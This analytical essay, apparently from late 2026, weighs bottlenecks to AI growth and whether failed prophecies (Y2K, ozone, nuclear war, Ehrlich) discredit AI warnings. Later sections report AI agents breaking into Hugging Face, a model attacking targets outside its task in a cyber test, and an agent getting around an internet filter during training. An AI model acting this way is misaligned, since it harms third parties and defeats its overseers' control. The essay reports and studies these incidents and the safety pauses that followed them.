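The main shortages in 2026 were in things that take years to build. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. A company can open a data centre in two to three years, but power plants and transmission lines usually take longer. Some American developers therefore plan to generate their own electricity from natural gas. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and turbines are now scarce as well.

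The technology companies can also no longer pay for the growth in their capital spending entirely out of their own funds, so it depends on lenders and shareholders who expect a return. The IEA expects this spending to grow by another 75% in 2026, and five of the companies already spend more than the world invests in producing oil and gas.

These bottlenecks already affect the IEA's projection. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but the agency expects their use to grow by about 25% a year from then on, tripling by 2030. At 50% a year, it would rise 7.6-fold. The agency also thinks demand could exceed its projection after 2030, partly because the shortages are attracting investment in new factories and power equipment. It therefore treats the bottlenecks as a delay, and it expects AI electricity use to keep rising every year, but more slowly.

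Growiec and Prettner name energy, the grid, cooling and chip miniaturisation as possible constraints, but assume that enough investment will prevent them from holding back growth. That may be reasonable for a model of the long run, but it is little help in forecasting the next five years, for which most of the important equipment is already on order or delayed.

### Whether progress had slowed by September 2026

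As of September 2026, shortages of data, power or money had not visibly slowed the growth of AI capabilities. Epoch AI reported that month that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The newest leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was roughly on that trend.

METR's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80% success rate, was doubling every four months or slightly longer. The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to earlier METR data implied less than one more doubling after August 2025, but the best model's horizon more than tripled within six months.

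METR's recent figures are less certain than they look. A correction in March 2026 lowered some of them by up to 20%, but with a doubling time of four months, that is only about five weeks of progress. More importantly, METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and one model had reached that level by May. If scores now level off, the tests may be the cause. Scores on many AI benchmarks follow an S-curve simply because they can't exceed 100%.

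Growth in training computing is harder to track, because companies often keep the figures secret. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Growiec and Prettner wrote in April 2026 that it had recently grown much faster than Moore's Law, which they put at 20 to 30% a year. Much of the difference comes from higher spending, and forecasters can calculate a limit on that spending.

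### Spending that triples every year

The next table shows yearly capital spending on AI as a share of world output if spending triples every year, and if it grows by 75% a year, the rate the IEA expects for 2026. Both cases start at $400 billion in 2025, roughly what the largest technology companies spent on capital that year. This slightly overstates AI spending, since those companies also spend on other things. In both cases, world output starts at about $117 trillion in 2025, the International Monetary Fund's estimate, and grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

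| Year | Spending triples each year | Spending grows 75% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2026 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 2027 | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 2028 | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 2029 | 23% | 2.6% |
| 2030 | 65% | 4.4% |
| 2031 | 186% | 7.3% |
| 2032 | 531% | 12% |

AI spending that triples every year passes a tenth of world output in 2029 and exceeds all of it in 2031. If it grows 75% a year, it passes a tenth in 2032. The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything, including houses, roads and factories, so a tenth for AI alone would be extraordinary. The starting figure has little effect on these dates. If the true figure were only $40 billion, spending that triples every year would reach any given share just over two years later.

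Faster economic growth would postpone the limit but not remove it. If AI immediately made world output grow by 30% a year, spending that grew by 75% a year would pass a tenth of world output in 2037. By then the world economy would be more than 20 times its present size.

The limit on spending, like the limit from waste heat, has a mechanism and a rough date, but it arrives sooner. Growth in spending has to slow sharply by the early 2030s, and earlier if investors lose patience. One scenario assumes that spending grows by 75% a year until 2031, a dollar buys 30% more computing each year and algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year. The computing bought each year, adjusted for better algorithms, would then rise about 34,000-fold between 2025 and 2031. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to make AI transformative before spending growth slows.

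### Who expects a slowdown

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread on his essays about AI and computing. As part of his case, he estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that an improvement requiring 100 times more computing when a model answers questions would require about 10,000 times more if achieved through reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training, but once it costs about as much as the rest of training, each further tenfold increase multiplies the total cost.

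If Ord is right, the fast progress since 2024 came partly from a cheap opportunity that developers could use only once. That is compatible with his work on intelligence explosions, where he allows that growth may continue for many orders of magnitude before levelling off.

Others don't expect any limit to hold AI back so soon. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined power, chip production, data and the delays in moving information between chips. It concluded that by 2030 developers could probably do training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), AI could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend holds. AI that speeds up AI research might find better algorithms before the money runs short.

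Epoch assessed what is physically feasible and left open whether anyone would pay for it. Anthropic extrapolates a trend and has a commercial interest in investors believing it will continue. Ord's forecast has the advantage of a mechanism that applies to the specific method behind recent gains, but his figures come from a few published charts. The results for 2027 should show who is closer, if METR or someone else has built long enough tasks by then.

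### Slower growth and reversal

Slower growth in spending would affect AI very differently from a fall in spending. On the same assumptions of 30% better hardware and 2.5-fold better algorithms each year, the effective computing that companies buy grows tenfold in about 1.3 years if spending rises by 75% a year, and in about two years if spending stays constant. Progress is a third slower with constant spending, but still fast by the standards of most industries.

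Even if companies stopped buying chips, AI's abilities might not decline. Suppose a fifth of the chips wear out each year. If algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, the remaining chips could do twice as much useful work each year as the year before. The amount would hold steady if algorithms improved only about 1.3-fold a year, the bottom of the range for algorithmic progress. The result could be worse because, as Thompson and colleagues suggest, researchers need computing power to find and test better algorithms.

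A shortage of data can't cause a decline the way a shortage of oil can. Hubbert's curve falls because burning oil uses up the stock. Developers can reuse the same text for each new model, so a training set that already includes all public text stays the same size. A finished model also keeps its abilities, and its owner can keep running copies. The same is broadly true of electricity, since a grid with no spare capacity prevents expansion but doesn't shut down the data centres already connected to it.

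Investment is the input most likely to reverse. Data centres take two to three years to build, and annual spending that grows 75% a year rises three- to fivefold in that time. If customers wanted less than companies expected, much of the excess would already be under construction, the kind of overshoot described in *The Limits to Growth*. Spending would then fall, and economies that depended on the construction could shrink. But the buildings and chips would remain, as the fibre-optic cables did when many telecommunications companies failed after 2000, and lower prices would make them available for other uses.

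AI would actually lose ability only if equipment were destroyed or people decided to stop using it. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could cut off new supplies for years. The IEA notes that combatants have already targeted data centres in conflict zones. Both dangers are real, but we can't estimate their likelihood from past growth curves.

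## Warnings followed by action: Y2K, the ozone layer and nuclear war

Ehrlich's famine forecast failed because he misjudged farmers and families. A warning can also fail to come true because people believe it and remove the danger. Such a warning may still have been correct if it said that disaster would follow unless somebody acted.

When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the warning was sound or a false alarm. Suppose a sound warning concerns a danger with a 90% chance of ending in disaster, which action would cut to 5%, and a false alarm concerns one with a 5% chance whatever anyone does. If people act on both, each danger has a 95% chance of passing without disaster.

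| | Chance that nothing happens if nobody acts | Chance that nothing happens if people act |
|---|---|---|
| Sound warning | 10% | 95% |
| False warning | 95% | 95% |

If nobody acts and nothing happens, the warning was probably false, because that outcome is 9.5 times as likely for a false warning as for a sound one. If people act and nothing happens, the outcome is not evidence either way, because it is equally likely for both kinds of warning. Any failed forecaster can therefore claim that action prevented the disaster. That claim is believable only if people dealt with the danger before the deadline and there is separate evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

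### Two-digit years

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because programmers stored years as two digits to save computer memory, which cost around $1 per byte in the early 1960s, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. They expected owners to replace the software long before 2000, but many kept it. A program that subtracts two-digit years would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 34 in 1999 and −65 in 2000.

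Engineers could test this warning early by setting a computer's clock forward and watching what failed. By February 1999, when the committee published that report, people had found faults in medical devices, water and electricity controls and runway lighting.

Repairs cost more than companies had expected. AT&T's estimate rose from $300 million to $900 million. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Some of this money paid for new computers that organisations would have bought a few years later anyway.

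Hundreds of failures followed in January 2000, but the committee found that none caused serious disruption. Some Medicare payments were late, credit card companies billed some customers twice, and a US spy satellite system worked less well for a time. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages for several months and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

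The Y2K warning was wrong about the chips built into machinery. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Better testing corrected the estimate for chips, but the fault in software was real and people repaired it.

### Countries that did little

Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia, which spent less per head than the United States and still had few problems. These countries are closest to the table's "nobody acts" column, so their experience seems to show that most of the American spending was unnecessary.

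The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) replied that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when things went wrong. That explanation is weaker for Italy and Spain. The Senate committee offered other explanations. Late starters could use tools and experience that Americans had already paid for, and multinational companies repaired their own sites abroad. Many organisations set their computer clocks back as a temporary fix or kept extra staff ready to run equipment by hand.

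Italy did repair some systems, so its good results can't show what would have happened if nobody anywhere had acted. But they suggest that many organisations could have managed more cheaply by repairing only their most important systems in advance and fixing the rest if they failed. Not everyone could have waited, because the latecomers relied on tools that others had already developed.

The number of failures abroad is also uncertain. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had found many there. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

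American officials concluded that the money was well spent. According to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, argued that company boards would never have allowed hundreds of millions of dollars of unnecessary spending. This argument is weak because directors could expect lawsuits after a failure but little blame for overspending. The Senate committee also called the effort justified, but it had helped to lead it. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*, no government, private or academic body had looked into the question since. The software warning was sound, but whether it justified spending $100 billion in the United States is still unresolved.

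### A warning before anyone had seen damage

Companies once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In a 1974 paper in *Nature*, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they last for 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which reacts in two steps:

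Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any ozone loss. The US National Academy of Sciences then lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from 16.5% in 1979 to between 2 and 4% in 1984. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the icy clouds of the polar stratosphere. Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but nobody had foreseen where the worst loss would occur or how soon.

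Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it only required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use within about a decade, but later amendments banned CFCs. Every country has ratified the treaty, and by 2026 its parties had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. A shared fund, with $695 million for 2027 to 2029, helps developing countries comply.

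### The ozone layer without the treaty

In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues estimated the effect of the Montreal Protocol by simulating an atmosphere in which production of ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers.

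The assumed growth rate is open to the same objection as Jevons's figure for coal, because demand might have levelled off. Growth of 3% a year from 1980 to 2065 multiplies production by 12, and demand might have stopped growing long before that. But prices would not have pushed companies towards a substitute, because the price of a spray can did not include the damage to the ozone layer. Even at constant production, chlorine would have kept building up in the stratosphere for decades, since CFCs last so long. Slower growth would have reduced and delayed the damage but not prevented it.

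The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor test of the treaty. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which held very cold air in place. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. Newman estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak.

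Scientists can separate the effect of the weather from that of the treaty because they measure the chemicals as well as the hole. Since 2000, the amount of these chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor an official assessment every four years. The 2022 edition forecast that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The core report of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), comes out at the end of the year.

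Recovery could take longer than the 2022 dates suggest. The Pulse of NH reports that researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s. Factories are still allowed to use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that the resulting emissions are typically 3.6% of production, compared with 0.5% in their reference case. If emissions continue at that rate, they expect the ozone layer outside the polar regions to recover about seven years later.

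### Nuclear war and the odds around 1960

Warnings of nuclear war are much harder to judge, because nobody can test them by changing a computer's clock, as with Y2K, or measure the danger in the air, as with the ozone layer. In December 1960 the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists that some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years if there was no agreement on nuclear tests and the arms race sped up and spread to more countries. In a 1951 essay in *The Atlantic*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected one of three outcomes by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable: the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government. A remark often attributed to him compares peace between nuclear powers to walking a tightrope, which a man might manage for ten minutes but not for 200 years.

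Both deadlines passed without a nuclear war. Snow's forecast might count as a warning that people heeded, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. But most of the other things he feared did happen. The two largest arsenals kept growing, and France and China soon had bombs of their own.

The next table shows, for several levels of yearly risk, the chance of going 70 years without a nuclear war and the chance of one in the next 30 years.

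| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 70 years without one | Chance of one in the next 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 3% |
| 1% | 49% | 26% |
| 2% | 24% | 45% |
| 5% | 3% | 79% |

If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would have had about an even chance of avoiding one for 70 years. Going that long without a nuclear war is good evidence against a steady risk of 5% or more a year, but it is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%. Someone who initially thought 0.1% and 1% equally plausible would still give 1% a chance of about one in three. These figures also don't account for the fact that nobody would be alive to make the estimate after a war that killed everyone.

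A 90% chance of nuclear war within ten years, which is lower than Snow claimed, is equivalent to about 21% a year. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without nuclear war is about one in ten million, so the risk can't have stayed that high. It could have been that high in 1960 and fallen later, as governments set up a hotline and put electronic locks on weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even.

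### Near misses

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US ships dropped small practice charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member's later account, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked with radar stations, which had detected no missiles. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

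People who think the risk is high can point out that Petrov was guessing. Others can answer that he had no authority to launch anything, and that his superiors would have had to make further mistakes before a war began. Suppose the world has been through ten such incidents. The chance of avoiding war in all ten was about 60% if each had a 5% chance of ending in war, and about 95% if each had a 0.5% chance. Near misses make a negligible risk harder to believe, but the records of what went wrong and who noticed don't show which of these numbers is closer.

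### What made action possible

| | Y2K | Ozone layer | Nuclear war | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault with a known repair | Yes | Yes | No agreed repair | No |
| Measurable signal before disaster | Yes | Yes | Only near misses | Partly |
| Available substitute | Yes | Yes | No | For some uses |
| Few producers | No | Yes | Yes | For the leading models |

Y2K shows that a warning can lead to action even when millions of organisations have to act. Each had to repair its own computers and would have suffered if it had done nothing. CFC makers had no such reason to stop, because the damage fell on everyone. Action was easier because one company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. DuPont resisted regulation for years, but by 1988 it was developing substitutes it could sell, and that year it promised to end CFC production. Some of those substitutes are powerful greenhouse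 gases, and a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol now restricts them.

Having few producers is not enough to get a dangerous technology phased out. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but none has found a substitute it trusts to deter the others.

AI resembles the ozone case mainly in having few producers, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Customers could use weaker or more specialised systems for many tasks, but a company that gave up its best model would expect to lose business to competitors. Outsiders also have less to measure with AI. Atmospheric instruments can detect gases that countries fail to report, as the Ozone Secretariat describes for the greenhouse gas HFC-23. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show what a company is training inside it.

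Safety tests are the nearest equivalent in AI to the Y2K tests that set computer clocks forward. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which switched off the filters that block cyberattacks and gave models tasks in a simulated network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The test measures only one kind of behaviour, and it does not show engineers what to change in the model, whereas Y2K engineers knew which line of code to fix.

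### How people might argue over the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

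In September an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training. The company then announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

The break-in was real, so warnings about harm on that scale have already come true, but we don't yet know whether warnings of catastrophe will. If no catastrophe has happened by 2035, some people will credit the pauses, and others will say the models were never dangerous enough to need them. The disagreement has already begun. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had delayed a Meta model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down.

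A quiet period during a short pause doesn't show whether the danger was real. Even if the risk of catastrophe were 10% a year, two weeks would account for only about 0.4 percentage points of it. A short pause is useful mainly because of what a company fixes before it resumes. Critics may later cite the clean records of companies that never paused, as they cited Italy and Spain after Y2K, even if those companies had copied safeguards that others developed.

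OpenAI could reduce the ambiguity by running the same model in a sealed simulation, first with the old safeguards and then with the new ones, and publishing how often it left its assigned task with each. If the rate fell from 30% to 1%, say, the new safeguards would clearly have made a difference. People could still disagree about whether the old behaviour would have led to a catastrophe, because that depends on what the model could have done outside the simulation and whether anyone would have stopped it.

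## Whether failed prophecies discredit warnings about AI

People who compare warnings about AI with earlier scares usually run four claims together:

- Warnings of catastrophe are usually false.
- Warnings about AI repeat the reasoning mistakes of earlier warnings.
- Warnings spread because the public wants stories of doom.
- Nobody can refute a forecaster who gives no date.

Only the first two, if true, would make an AI catastrophe less likely. A warning can be popular and undated and still be correct.

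### The published comparisons

Bailey lists four forecasts. The philosopher Bertrand Russell told *Playboy* in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against the human race surviving the century. Ehrlich predicted mass famine in the 1970s. In 1970 S. Dillon Ripley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, predicted that 75% of animal species would be extinct before 2000. The geologist Colin Campbell predicted in 2002 that world oil production would peak around 2022 and that the consequences would include war and starvation.

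*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. Pessimists Archive compares Yudkowsky to Ehrlich, describing both as fatalists with too much reputation at stake to question their own views. It predicts that Yudkowsky will still be announcing the end long after people have stopped listening.

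Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium tries to explain why such scares keep coming. He dates the first widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War. Fears of nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming followed, and AI joined them after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In his account, a successful scare goes through roughly these stages:

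1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their logic is usually sound, given their assumptions.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two. The arguments are looser, but the more careful writers still state their assumptions.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the qualifications.
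4. After 20 or 30 years without a disaster, most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

Landau-Taylor agrees with the old warnings that technology's power to destroy increases over time, so he thinks we must be closer to a real catastrophe than people were in 1918. He doesn't think we can infer from this whether the catastrophe is five years away or 500.

### Are warnings usually false?

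Bailey's list can't show how often warnings fail, because he was looking for failures. Even if half of 200 famous warnings had come true, he could still have found four that hadn't.

Alexander made a similar point in a 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay about the "coffeepocalypse" argument, his name for the claim that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. Coffee might be weak evidence if it had been picked at random from all past warnings. When an advocate picks the example, it shows only that people have worried needlessly at least once, which everybody already knew. Alexander responds with examples of dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. He adds that even the fear of coffee had some basis, since monarchs thought coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who organised in them did contribute to the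 Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

Several forecasts on the published lists also look less like failures on inspection. Russell put the odds at three to one against survival, which left a 25% chance of surviving, so the outcome counts against his forecast without refuting it. Bailey called Campbell's forecast a failure in mid-2023, about a year after the predicted peak, which was too early to know whether oil production had peaked.

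The oddest example is in the CSIS essay, where Lewis mocks a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, because Covid-19 killed only 7 million people in three years. That figure includes only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Someone who took the warning seriously in 2019 would have been far better prepared than someone who dismissed it as panic. Lind (2026) also uses the pandemic as a comparison in his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, but his argument that existing laws can deal with AI, with some changes, doesn't depend on it.

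Landau-Taylor's history has similar problems. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through aerial bombing. War began seven years later, bombers destroyed whole cities, and about 7% of Europe's people died. Landau-Taylor is right that civilisation survived, and he points out that the Thirty Years' War killed a similar share. But a government that had prepared for air raids because of Baldwin's speech would have benefited.

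Landau-Taylor also counts the fear of pollution as a failed prophecy and credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving the problem. But the same passage includes cases of governments acting on a warning. He says that most wealthy countries made companies install the new filters and treatment systems, and he lists the replacement of CFCs among the successes.

How often warnings fail depends heavily on how we score them. Every warning so far has failed if only the end of civilisation counts, but Alexander thinks plenty of prophecies have come true if mass death is enough, and he mentions the Second World War and AIDS. In Astral Codex Ten's selection of replies, one reader says a sceptic would answer that nobody predicted those events far enough in advance. That is a fair objection to his examples, but it doesn't show that most warnings are false.

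### Does the AI warning repeat Ehrlich's mistake?

Pessimists Archive's main lesson from Ehrlich is that people can innovate their way out of scarcity. Ehrlich underestimated human ingenuity, and people who worry about AI might be making the same error.

Warnings about AI, though, concern systems that could themselves be ingenious and might work around whatever people tried, whereas a shortage of wheat doesn't adapt when somebody breeds a better seed. One reader replied to the Pessimists Archive essay that it is very hard to win against an enemy smarter than you, and that a billion AIs as clever as Einstein, all working towards one goal, could probably destroy the world. More ingenuity was bound to help with famine, but it could make the danger from AI worse if people don't control it.

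This contrast applies fully only to an AI that has already escaped control. Before then, engineers can study how models fail, improve the safeguards and use other AI systems to help. Forecasting catastrophe by projecting growth in AI ability while assuming that safety methods won't improve would repeat Ehrlich's mistake. Yudkowsky avoids it in one respect, because he argues that the methods have to work on the first attempt, so later improvements would come too late. The history of Indian agriculture can't settle whether he is right, because that depends on how AI systems behave.

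Pessimists Archive also makes arguments about AI itself. Yudkowsky has compared people fighting a superhuman AI with a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program. The essay replies that chess has fixed rules and that a program can practise it millions of times, neither of which is true of the world. It also says he assumes that extra intelligence never brings diminishing returns. These objections deserve an answer, but their strength does not depend on whether Ehrlich was right about famine.

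Landau-Taylor identifies a different shared error, the jump from "this is possible in principle" to "this will happen soon". One of his examples is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, in which she assumed a path she admitted was "relatively unrealistic" because it was simpler to analyse. He also objects to surveys of researchers' guesses about when superhuman AI will arrive, and concludes that the experts "just kind of feel a vibe" that it will be soon.

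Landau-Taylor's criticism is reasonable when applied to surveys, since adding up a thousand guesses doesn't produce knowledge that none of the people had. It is less fair to forecasts based on measured progress. Someone who expects AI to do month-long tasks within a few years can point to a trend in the length of tasks AI has completed. But that trend supports only a forecast of ability. No comparable measurement gives a date for a catastrophe, so the criticism still applies when a writer moves from "very capable AI by 2030" to "everyone dead by 2030" without a separate argument.

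Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker as saying that people who fear AI begin with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. Long chains do make a conclusion less likely. But if extinction requires five steps, each with an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole chain still has a 33% chance, which would be alarming. Alexander has put the risk at 20%, which would correspond to five steps at about 72% each. For the total to fall below 1%, the steps would have to average less than 40%. A critic therefore has to say which steps are unlikely and why, and show that no other route leads to the same result.

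### The demand for doom

Landau-Taylor writes that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. Lewis suggests several sources of this demand. Nuclear weapons gave people a real reason to fear technology, and decades of films sustained that fear. The 2008 financial crisis and failed wars then weakened Americans' trust that anyone could manage change, and writers competing for attention online found that frightening stories attract a larger audience. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert interviewed by Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, thinks people fear extinction by AI mainly because of science fiction and the entertainment industry.

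All of this could be true, but it would explain the spread of a true warning just as well as the spread of a false one. If people repeat frightening stories because they like them, whether or not they are accurate, a warning's popularity is not evidence for or against it.

Demand is also a poor explanation for the timing of the fear. Stories of robot uprisings go back at least to the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, but Landau-Taylor himself says that the fear reached the wider public only after 2022. The appetite for such stories had existed for a century by then, but people could now talk to a machine that seemed to understand them.

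When Mounk asked Kaplan about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, Kaplan compared the risk of extinction by AI with the risk that hostile aliens will land tomorrow. The incident is a long way from extinction, and Kaplan may be right that people read too much into it. But the evidence for the two risks differs, because investigators have records of what these agents did and nobody has observed an alien.

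Financial interest is a better reason for suspicion than popular taste. Another reader in the same selection of replies proposed that most threats don't materialise when the people announcing them gain from being believed, like a salesman who frightens you and then sells you the remedy. This rule applies to AI companies, which look more impressive to investors if their products sound powerful enough to be dangerous. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the industry of cultivating a myth that only its geniuses can understand what they have made.

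The suggestion that people warn about AI for money applies much less well to those who gave up a position in order to speak. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the dangers, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Their departures count against a financial motive, though they don't show that the warnings are correct. Companies also have an interest in playing down the danger, because alarmed voters might want to regulate them.

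### Warnings without a date

Landau-Taylor observes that the most careful writers describe only possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong. Yudkowsky deliberately gives no date for superhuman AI. Pessimists Archive asks by what date he would admit his mistake if doom hadn't come, and answers that he never will.

Alexander defends some undated warnings with an example released on the SSC Podcast in December 2024. A patient wants to try a new drug, and his doctor says 100 mg might not be safe. He takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. He decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander concludes that saying "maybe it will happen now" doesn't count as a failed prediction.

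The example is more useful with probabilities. Suppose the doctor thinks the lethal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg.

| Dose | Chance that it kills, if every smaller dose was safe |
|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% |
| 250 mg | 8% |
| 500 mg | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 33% |

Safe outcomes discredit a warning more when the warning was more confident. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 75% chance of surviving the first three doses of a drug. If the patient survives, that is little reason to doubt the doctor, and the next dose is more dangerous because each increase is larger than the last. But if the doctor had put the chance of death at 90% for every dose, the patient would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving all three, so his survival would be strong evidence that the doctor was wrong.

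Failed prophecies also discredit warnings about what people have already tried. If a patient takes 500 mg of a drug every day for a year without harm, the doctor should stop worrying about that dose. Similarly, years of ordinary use have shown that models like GPT-4 don't cause catastrophes on their own, but this is weaker evidence about a model that can work unsupervised for weeks.

Most of the AI warnings that critics describe as false alarms resemble the doctor's. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried about misinformation and similar misuse. It never claimed that the model might end the world. The open letter of March 2023 called for laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It said that such AI "can pose profound risks", but did not predict what the next model would do.

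A few proposals came closer to being failed warnings. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society published a report that put models trained with as few as 10^23 calculations in a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released Llama 2, which was above that threshold, for anyone to download. Nothing terrible followed, so the threshold was almost certainly too low.

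Landau-Taylor's complaint is still partly right. A forecaster who never risks being wrong can't build a track record, so readers have no reason to trust that forecaster's judgment about timing. They have to assess the argument instead, which is more work, and understandably many don't bother.

### How sceptics' predictions have fared

Bailey thinks failed prophecies show how poor human foresight is. If so, we should also distrust forecasts that AI will turn out fine. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* names the mistake of inferring that nothing bad will happen because nobody knows what will happen. Bailey would rather rely on trial and error, which is how people usually learn to handle a new technology. Trial and error works as long as people survive their errors and can correct them, and the dispute is about whether that will hold for AI.

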